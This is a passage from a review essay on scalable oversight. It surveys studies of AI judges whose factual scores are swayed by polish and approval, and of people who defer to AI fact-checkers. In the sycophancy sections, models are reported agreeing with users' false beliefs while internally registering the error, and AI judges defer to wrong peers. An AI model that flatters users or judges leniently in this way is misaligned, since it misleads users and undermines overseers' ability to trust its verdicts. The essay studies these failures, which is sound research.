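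The effect appeared in all eight models tested, which came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models were no more resistant to it. All eight are much older than the leading models of late 2026.

### Whether the axis means "good" or "yes"

All three tasks that defined an axis required the model to choose between two verdicts: support or oppose, positive or negative, right or wrong. The activations came from just before the model gave its verdict, so the direction in which they varied most could reflect which verdict was coming, and the axis might encode "yes" more than "good". This would also explain the TruthfulQA results, because a push towards "yes" helps when the right answer is "yes" and hurts when it is "no". Lu and colleagues partly accept this reading. They describe the axis as a signal for endorsing or rejecting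 a proposition, and predict that it should have little influence on tasks like working out 3 + 8, where the model takes no stance.

Their supplementary results support the same conclusion. In seven of the eight models, a statement's position on the axis predicted the model's own answer better than it predicted the truth. Gemma 2 9B, for example, was right about alphabetical order only 51% of the time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the axis scored 1.00 for predicting the model's answers and 0.71 for predicting the truth. The exception was the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, where the axis predicted the truth almost perfectly (0.999) although only 78% of the model's answers were right.

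The axis seems to encode something broader than "yes", something like positive against negative in general. In one test the prompt offered two words without asking a question. Steering towards support made the model favour the positive word ("correct" over "incorrect") but had no clear effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". Steering also made the model classify news headlines as more positive when it could reply only "M" or "N". A general positive-negative axis is closer to "good" than "yes" is, but it is so broad that finding "right" at the positive end is not very surprising.

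The correlation of 0.995 also sounds like more than it is. It compares the positions of the same statements on two axes, and two quite different axes can put statements in nearly the same positions. The correlation between the two directions themselves was 0.640, and for the word axis it was 0.556. To see how both figures can be right, let t be a statement's position on the true-or-false axis and u its position on a direction at right angles to it. If the value axis overlaps with the true-or-false axis by 0.64, a statement's position on it is 0.64t + 0.77u. Suppose the statements are spread 12 times as widely along t as along u. The correlation between t and the position on the value axis is then

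(0.64 × 12) / √((0.64 × 12)² + 0.77²) = 0.995

even though the two directions are about 50 degrees apart. Lu and colleagues defined the true-or-false axis as the direction in which these statements were most spread out, which makes a result like this easier to get. Still, two unrelated directions in a space of this size would have a correlation near zero, so 0.640 is a substantial overlap. In the other seven models it ranged from 0.38 to 0.80.

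The larger gap, for the question of AI overseers, is that no model in these experiments checked another model's response. The researchers moved the activations towards "right" themselves. Entanglement would mean that polish moved them, so that rewriting "About 12 minutes" as an elegant sentence shifted a judge's activations in that direction. In the linear model F = aT + bQ + error, steering along this axis adds a constant to F for both true and false claims. This makes the judge more lenient but doesn't measure b, the effect of Q on F.

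A model may also barely use a direction on its own, even if the direction works for steering. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, using small models that moved through a maze described in text. An unavoidable wind carried the model to a reward or a punishment, and the researchers extracted a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones. In Qwen3-4B, adding this direction changed 3.8% of moves, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1%. But an advance warning of a bad wind changed about 41% of moves, and removing the direction hardly affected how differently the model behaved after good and bad warnings (0.303 against 0.313). Lu and colleagues steered by adding their axis, so their results don't show how much the models depend on it without steering.

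### Separate directions for truth, agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found it fairly easy to change truth, agreement or approval in a model without changing the others, which should be hard if a single axis controlled all three. The researchers used sums and simple facts that the models answered correctly when asked neutrally. For example, a user states a belief about 18 − 12, and the model agrees either that it is 6 (genuine agreement) or that it is 5 (sycophantic agreement). Some replies also flatter the user. The researchers calculated a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activations without it from the average activations with it.

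The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers, which fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2. In this model and two smaller ones, steering along one direction mostly changed only the matching behaviour.

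Both kinds of agreement repeat the user's claim, but they differ in whether the claim is true. So by the middle layers, the activations contain information about truth that is separate from the verdict. This is fairly strong evidence against a single axis for everything, at least for facts the model knows well. It is weaker evidence about approval, since flattering a user differs from approving of a response.

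*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. In twelve open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, many of the heads most active when a model evaluated a false statement were also the most active when a user pressed it to agree with one. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated claims stayed about the same (69% and 70%). Overlapping sets of heads were also active on matters of opinion, but their output was nearly perpendicular to the signal for factual error, so the same heads can carry separate signals for two judgements.

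Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, describe a different process, in which a user's stated opinion enters the computation early and biases the retrieval of the answer. The difference matters for oversight because, if Pandey is right, a probe could catch an error that the model detected but didn't report. If the opinion has already affected retrieval, there may be no correct answer left to find. Both accounts could be right about different prompts, since Chen, Ying and colleagues also found that a bare "Are you sure?" works through other attention heads, which suppress the model's original correct answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that a truth probe's reading on Qwen2.5-7B changed with whichever answer the model kept during a conversation, so a probe's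 reading is evidently not a fixed record of what the model believes.

Models also represent truth when they aren't asked to judge it. *Social Priors* (2026) finds a truth direction in Qwen3-32B using statements with no question attached, and this direction perfectly separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements. Negation is a useful check because adding "not" to a true statement, such as "Sunlight takes eight minutes to reach the Earth", makes it false, so a probe could learn to track the "not" instead of truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that this is largely what happens in early layers. At layer 7 of one model, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and one that doesn't reverse explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the direction that doesn't reverse was dominant.

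These findings are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, because a model could have separate information about truth, agreement and praise and combine it into one signal when prompted for a verdict. Perfect separation of simple statements doesn't show how much weight quality gets in that combination. Finding out would require checking whether the truth reading for a false claim changes when the claim is better written.

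### Moral, grammatical and economic value

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tests whether models confuse three kinds of "good": moral, grammatical and economic value. None of these is truth, so the paper's "value entanglement" differs from the entanglement of approval and factual assessment, but its method could easily be used to check for that as well.

They wrote 17 sentences describing actions from very immoral to very moral, such as selling counterfeit cancer medication or donating a kidney to a stranger. Each sentence has four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so morality and grammar vary independently across the 68 sentences. For a second set of 68, they kept the grammar correct and varied the price of a background object across four levels, using, for example, a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on a nurse's wrist. About 41 people rated each sentence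 in the first set, and their morality and grammar ratings were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.05).

Many models did worse. These are the correlations between the models' ratings and the relevant standards, with people's ratings as the standard for grammar and morality and retail prices for economic value:

| Model | Grammar rating with grammar | Grammar rating with morality | Economic rating with price | Economic rating with morality |
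|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 out of 10. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water, which arguably contains an error. Moral content affected the grammar ratings, but bad grammar didn't lower the moral ratings.

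The effect on economic ratings appeared in both open-weight and closed-weight models, but the effect on grammar was absent in the closed-weight models and in some open ones, such as Qwen3 32B. The two effects also vary separately across models. Gemma 3 27B has a large effect on grammar and a small one on price, while Qwen3 32B has a large effect on price and none on grammar. If one general sense of "good" influenced every rating, a model with one effect should usually have the other.

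The evidence for the economic result is also weaker. The models' ratings could be compared only with retail prices, not with human ratings of economic value, and the models had to rate the economic value of each sentence. A sentence about a donated kidney and a cheap watch mentions more than one thing of value, so some of the moral influence could come from the models interpreting an odd question reasonably.

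Cho and colleagues found the same pattern inside the models. They built a direction for each kind of value from separate examples and measured where the 68 sentences fell on it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical positions correlated at up to 0.75. The moral and economic positions correlated positively in early layers (0.37) but strongly negatively in the middle layers (−0.80), which is hard to explain if the model uses a single shared scale. Both the base models and the versions with further training showed the overlap, so training on human feedback can't be the only cause.

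They then intervened on the moral direction while the models rated grammar and price, which improved the ratings. The correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. This is the clearest causal evidence in the study that moral content was interfering with the other judgements. Removing the moral direction hadn't worked reliably, so the researchers took the unusual step of reversing it, turning a morally good reading into an equally bad one. In a simple linear model this shouldn't help, because a rating with a reversed moral bias is as far off as one with the original bias. Perhaps the reversed part cancelled moral influence that reached the rating by other routes, but the researchers say they aren't sure why reversal worked better.

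### Bias directions inside judges

The July 2026 study by Xu and colleagues examined models as they judged answers. Unfavourable surface changes to the answers lowered average scores for all seven judges, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B on a ten-point scale, while favourable changes raised them by at most 0.24 points. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful even lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on all nine benchmarks. If this cue also lowered a factual score, b would be negative for it.

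For three open-weight judges, Xu and colleagues took the cases where the score had shifted most, compared the activations for the original and altered answers, and extracted a direction for each type of bias. Adding the direction to an unaltered answer's activations produced the biased score, and subtracting it from an altered answer's activations brought the score back close to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

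Xu and colleagues also tested whether the different biases share one axis by steering with the direction for the wrong bias. This was at most about half as effective as using the right direction, but still roughly three to four times as effective as using a random one. So the biases partly overlap, much like the axes for value and truth. The shifts also didn't follow the directions in which answers varied most, which the researchers take as a sign that the judges weren't simply responding to low quality.

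A simple calculation from these directions predicted which altered answers a judge would mark down. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, it scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, while a language model that only read the text scored about 0.63. A developer could use this calculation to flag suspect scores. But the judges gave only one overall score, and nobody has reported whether shifting a judge's activations along these directions changes a separate rating of factual accuracy.

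### When a probe does better than the judge

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether a judge's activations contain a better judgement than the one it reports. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial answer pairs in the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better. The judges picked the answer that people preferred only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of presentation. A probe trained on the judges' activations was right 84.6% of the time.

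Some of that success came from surface features. On this benchmark, choosing the shorter answer is right about 80% of the time, so a probe can do well by learning that rule. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position, formatting and some other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%. This was still above the 50.7% it reached with randomly shuffled labels, so a real signal remained. The probe also had an advantage over the judges because only the probe learned from human labels.

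The gain depended strongly on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Accuracy of a rule using length alone | Judges' verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy part | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
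| PKU safety preferences | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

The probe helped a lot where answer length strongly predicted the label, and little or not at all elsewhere. It gave no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because a judge that sees only one answer can't be misled by a rival answer that is longer or comes first. When they applied a probe trained on other judges to a new judge, accuracy rose by 8 percentage points on LLMBar but fell slightly on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

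The probe recovers human preference. The researchers treat every label as a record of which answer people chose, and the labels may be biased. The JudgeBench result is the most relevant to fact-checking, because each pair in that benchmark contains one correct and one incorrect answer to a hard question. The probe did no better there than the judges' verdicts, and both were close to chance. The most likely explanation is that these judges mostly didn't know which answer was right, which would leave the probe nothing to recover.

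They also found a direction in the activations that carried the preference for longer answers. Removing it eliminated that preference (their measure went from 0.41 to −0.11) but didn't improve agreement with human labels. In the linear model, this corresponds to lowering b without raising a.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also distinguish between information that a probe can find, components that can change the verdict, and information that the judge actually used. They show the first two but do not establish which information the judge used.

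### Factual consistency in judges of summaries

The November 2026 study by Haldar and colleagues gets closer to factual assessment, because one of its four criteria is whether a summary agrees with its source. Two judges with about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored 1,600 news summaries. The researchers broke down the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites them as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained probes on the few dozen features that best tracked the ratings of human experts. The table gives each method's agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a negative number is worse than chance:

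| Criterion | Gemma 3 score | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5 score | Qwen 3.5 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Factual consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, though the gains for relevance could be due to chance. On factual consistency, the criterion that matters most here, they did worse with Gemma 3 but better with the other judge.

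The large gains for fluency partly reflect a difference in how experts and judges used the rating scale. Experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, and the judges usually gave less, perhaps because the rubric penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. The judges' rankings still agreed somewhat with the experts' (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30), but a probe trained on expert ratings also learns the experts' scale. When Haldar and colleagues used the same kind of training to adjust the judges' reported scores, the scores improved but still fell short of the probes.

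These probes predict expert ratings. A consistency rating is a judgement about facts, but only about whether a summary agrees with a source the judge can read, and a summary can faithfully repeat a false article. The experiment also shows only a correlation. A probe for truth about the world would need claims labelled for truth, with polish varying independently. Otherwise, it could learn to rely on polish, the same shortcut as the judge. Even an accurate probe might share its errors with probes on other models, as Gorbett and colleagues found.

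Haldar and colleagues also compared how sharply model judges and people separate the criteria, a comparison missing from the factor-collapse result on Arena-Hard. They measured how closely each rater's scores on one criterion matched the same rater's scores on another. Averaged over all pairs of the four criteria, the match was 0.45 for crowd workers, 0.05 for experts, 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5. By this measure, the judges separate the criteria about as sharply as experts do. The judges scored each criterion in its own prompt, which probably helped.

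The judges grouped the criteria differently from the experts. Experts' scores for factual consistency and fluency tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.43), while Gemma 3's tended to move in opposite directions (−0.42). Gemma 3's scores for coherence and fluency tended to rise together (0.53), but the experts' scores for that pair had a weak negative correlation (−0.17).

The measure also has a weakness as a test for halo, because it counts a difference in level as disagreement. If a judge always scored a summary's consistency two points above its fluency, one score would completely determine the other, yet the measure could be negative. Since both judges scored consistency high and fluency low, some of the apparent independence between the two scores may come from this difference in level.

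## Experiments with people who check facts with AI help

The judges described so far gave their verdicts alone. In many oversight schemes a person makes the final decision after seeing what an AI checker concluded, and that person can go wrong by deferring to the AI. The linear model needs another term for this:

F = aT + bQ + dV + error

V is the AI checker's verdict, 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and d measures how much the person's factual score depends on V when truth and presentation stay the same. Entanglement means that b is not zero, and deference means that d is positive. Most experiments with people provide evidence about d, because they vary how much of the AI's verdict people see without changing the answer.

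Deferring to the AI's verdict and favouring polished answers need different remedies. Hiding the verdict removes the deference but leaves the person's own taste for polish, which leads them to accept polished falsehoods whichever checker they use. Someone who defers accepts the checker's mistakes, so their errors are no longer independent of the checker's. If the checker is itself entangled, they also inherit its bias towards polish.

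### People swayed by the answer itself

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the clearest evidence about b in people. The researchers instructed language models to write either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the results. Since the style might change how many errors the models made, the researchers also marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers could see the style too, so their own marks may have some of the same bias.

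Some crowdworkers also saw an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a first impression of an answer and expect errors if that impression is bad, which is a form of the halo effect.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports a similar effect of length. Longer explanations made people more confident in answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This seems closer to entanglement than to deference, because the extra length added no information about which answers were right.

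### Sending the doubtful cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed study of deference in fact-checking. It used 1,918 sentences from responses that Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check a sentence in five steps. It split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, picked out verbatim quotes, explained what the quotes implied, and rated the claims and the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs (leaving about 33 on average), and took the majority verdict. They measured the checker's confidence as the share of the remaining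 runs that agreed with the majority, so if 20 of 33 runs rated the sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%.

This measure tracked accuracy fairly well, so Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used human verdicts for the other 280 sentences. The human verdicts came from crowdworkers who had no special training in fact-checking but could search the web.

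| Who gave the verdict | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with unaided human majorities for the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, but the people saw the AI's evidence without its judgment | 91.3% |

An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the human majority, which is still below the AI's accuracy.

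Routing worked because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where the AI was unsure. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. That is about 200 correct verdicts instead of 169, enough to raise accuracy on the whole set by 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, so the reported gain is probably a little too high. The method also doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes. The figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the sentences that no person checked.

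### Why evidence helped more than a verdict

To find out which kind of help works best on the doubtful sentences, Jain and colleagues gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. Some saw only search results. Others also saw the selected quotes, the reasoning, the judgment or the confidence score, in various combinations. These are the average accuracies of individual raters on the 280 sentences, split by whether the AI's overall judgment was right:

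| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments did much better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. Quotes without a conclusion helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and they were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy significantly.

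A plausible explanation is that a wrong verdict is easier to believe when it comes with an argument that cites sources. A rater who sees only the quotes has to draw their own conclusion, and the quotes may be accurate and relevant even when the AI has misread them. Raters had reason to doubt the AI's judgments, since its confidence score was low for all of these sentences, but seeing the judgments with the score still made raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. Written warnings that the help could be misleading didn't prevent this, and neither did a bonus for accurate raters in a further test of judgments shown with reasoning.

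It is less clear that showing a judgment alone is safe. When the AI was wrong, the effect of a judgment alone fell just short of statistical significance, as did the effects of some displays without judgments. In the regression, the largest of these non-significant effects was −0.343, while the effect of judgments with confidence, which reached significance, was −0.356. That difference is too small to support a firm distinction.

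The table also suggests why the best form of help depends on which sentences people receive. Compared with quotes alone, showing the AI's full reasoning and judgments gains about 7 points when the AI is right and loses about 19 when it is wrong. If those effects were the same for all sentences, the fuller display would be better only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The routing is designed to send people sentences on which the AI is right less often than that. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat quotes on sentences where the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI alone did better than people with any kind of help.

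The raters seem to have made mistakes mostly because they deferred to the AI. But the AI's reasoning was fluent, and nobody varied how well it was written, so some raters may have accepted a verdict partly because they liked the explanation.

### How practice changed the benefit

The 91.3% figure partly reflects the raters' experience as well as the evidence. To collect enough ratings for majority votes, Jain and colleagues opened that round to everyone who had taken part before. With the AI's quotes, the majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority vote in the first round.

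A later round with practised raters better separated the effect of practice from the effect of help. Individual raters without help were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%. When majorities of raters judged those sentences, overall accuracy was practically the same without help (90.3%) as with quotes (90.5%). So practice may account for much of the difference between 89.3% and 91.3%.

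The full output with confidence scores had become harmful, lowering individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. This makes sense if d stays positive while people improve. The AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so the more skilled raters became, the more accuracy they lost by deferring to it. A newer checker would presumably be more accurate than one built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but routing would again leave people with the cases that were hardest for it.

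### Explanations with and without the source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a larger effect of explanations. They had 162 people check AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had asked a model for plausible errors and edited them to match the correct answers in form. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an AI's explanation. Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and how often people accepted answers, from which one can estimate the errors they missed:

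| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 85.7% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | about 84% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | about 98% | about 60% |

The explanations made people accept nearly every answer, which does little harm when most answers are right. The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could have missed the problem.

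The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had actually prompted the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes produced objections anyway. People in this group couldn't consult the article, so apart from the explanations they had little else to judge the answers by. They trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted their sources, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more than the other groups did.

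Explanations did much less damage when people could easily open the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents with a click. People used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when the AI explained its verdict, 32.1% when it explained its uncertainty, and 35.5% when it explained neither. These differences could be due to chance.

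Still, the explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. People without an explanation did so 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for the two groups with explanations. The experiment used only eight claims, and the AI was wrong on half of them, so it may not have shown the harm from skipping documents when errors are rarer and people are less alert. Warren and colleagues had also redesigned the task to make people focus on whether the AI was reliable, which may have encouraged scepticism.

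Evidence doesn't fully protect people either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who had help checking claims were too confident in their wrong judgments, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were more confident in those judgments with retrieved passages than with explanations.

### Knowing that the model is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. This is realistic, since people rarely oversee a system they expect to be useless, and it makes deferring to the model reasonable. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. In the first of two studies, people were right only about 55% of the time on their own and the model was right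 75% of the time, so anyone who wanted a high score should mostly have copied its answers.

That study had 192 participants, who answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, questioned an OpenAI chatbot from 2023, and answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. The participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, which was better than their first guesses but worse than if they had always accepted the model's original answer.

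The arguments for both sides gave no significant overall advantage, but they reduced deference, and people who read them were more accurate on questions where the model's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. In 20 of the 72 conversations after which people correctly rejected the model's original answer, the chatbot itself had switched to arguing for the correct answer.

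The second study gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's argument for its answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its argument. This group scored 73% and the group without the list scored 74%, so the list didn't help. Experts had judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

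After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even in a second wave that paid them $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. If an argument contains five true statements and one false one, a person who verifies the five may feel surer of the conclusion. Web searches may also mislead anyone on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Ruling this out would require a large group to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers.

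A small group of ten unaided people was right 73% of the time. Seeing the model's answer therefore seems to have added almost nothing to overall accuracy, and it may have deprived the developer of an independent check. As with two AI checkers, agreement between a person and the model is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. If they were independent here, an answer that the model and an unaided person agreed on would be right 89% of the time, compared with 75% if people simply copied the model. Nobody measured how independent the ten people's errors were, so the 89% figure only illustrates how much deference can reduce the value of agreement.

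### Two advisers instead of one

Debate ought to reduce deference, because a judge who hears two opposing advisers can't agree with both. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the early experiments, which gave mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage and used weak models as judges, debate was no longer consistently better than having the judge answer directly. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from the quotes, much as raters at Google DeepMind benefited from evidence.

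These studies often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on factual claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, questioned GPT-4o advisers that cited sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

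Judges often deferred to a single adviser, even when it was wrong. When a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge switched to the adviser's answer in 51% of 140 sessions. When the judge started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, the judge switched in 75% of 83 sessions, so people could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

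Consultancy is an easy standard to beat, because a judge who defers to an adviser that is right half the time will be only 50% accurate. Recchia and colleagues used a model that was right 75% of the time. They knew of no published protocol with human judges that had beaten a modern model free to choose its own answer. In the Google DeepMind study, raters who saw two full AI outputs with opposite conclusions didn't over-rely on either, but they were 64.9% accurate, slightly less than raters without help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and may have ignored it.

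Carro and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with stronger debaters (two copies of Claude Opus 4.5) and little-known scientific and technological topics. They recruited about half of their judges from people with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Judges who started at 41.3% could have reached 50% by guessing, so the gain from debate is a little less impressive than it looks. Combining several people's votes after the debate, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

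Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts, after prompting each judge to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in being right gave way 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was alone in being wrong. Evidently AI judges can also defer to each other, sometimes to judges who are wrong. In panels of different models the pattern was reversed, though with three judges the change could be due to chance.

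*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a second adviser helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, including one in which Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only the proposer. Removing the rebuttals from the debate made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

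In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising correct solutions, so it had little to add. The judges also checked the solutions much less often after a critic had commented, and they summarised its disagreement instead of testing whether it was right. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend checking in advance whether a critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will verify what it says. With only five pairings, they can't separate the effects of these two conditions, since both held in three pairings and both failed in two.

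## Tests of judging procedures that keep fact-checking apart

Developers can also keep the same judge and change the steps it follows. The simplest change is to ask about the facts in a separate prompt. Other procedures make the judge write down its evidence first, check one claim at a time, disregard formatting, or look things up with tools. Few of the tests changed only the polish of a false claim, so most give only indirect evidence about b, the effect of presentation on a factual score.

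### One question per call

If a judge scores each criterion in its own call, one score can't influence the next. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli tested this on five criteria for 125 of the Brazilian essays, using 3,750 calls to six of the cheaper judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Median halo, the correlation between a judge's scores that remains after allowing for essay quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Sunkavalli added this test after registering the study's main predictions, so it is exploratory.

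Noise could explain part of the drop. If separate calls made individual scores more erratic, the correlations between them would also fall, and a judge that scored at random would have no halo. The reported result measures halo but not accuracy, so it can't rule this out.

The procedure needs five calls instead of one. All 110,571 calls in the audit cost about $460, or less than half a cent each, but the procedure would cost more for long responses, which a judge has to read five times.

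Some halo effect remained, probably because the same model still reads the same essay in every call. Separate calls keep the style score from affecting the factual score, but elegant prose may still make the judge more generous about an argument, even when the prompt covers only the argument.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that also uses two separate judge prompts. Models receive a document and a request, such as summarising the reasons for a fall in revenue. Three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) use one prompt to assess whether the response answers the request and the other to assess whether the document supports every claim in the response. A single unsupported claim is enough to fail the second test. The benchmark averages the three judges' factual scores.

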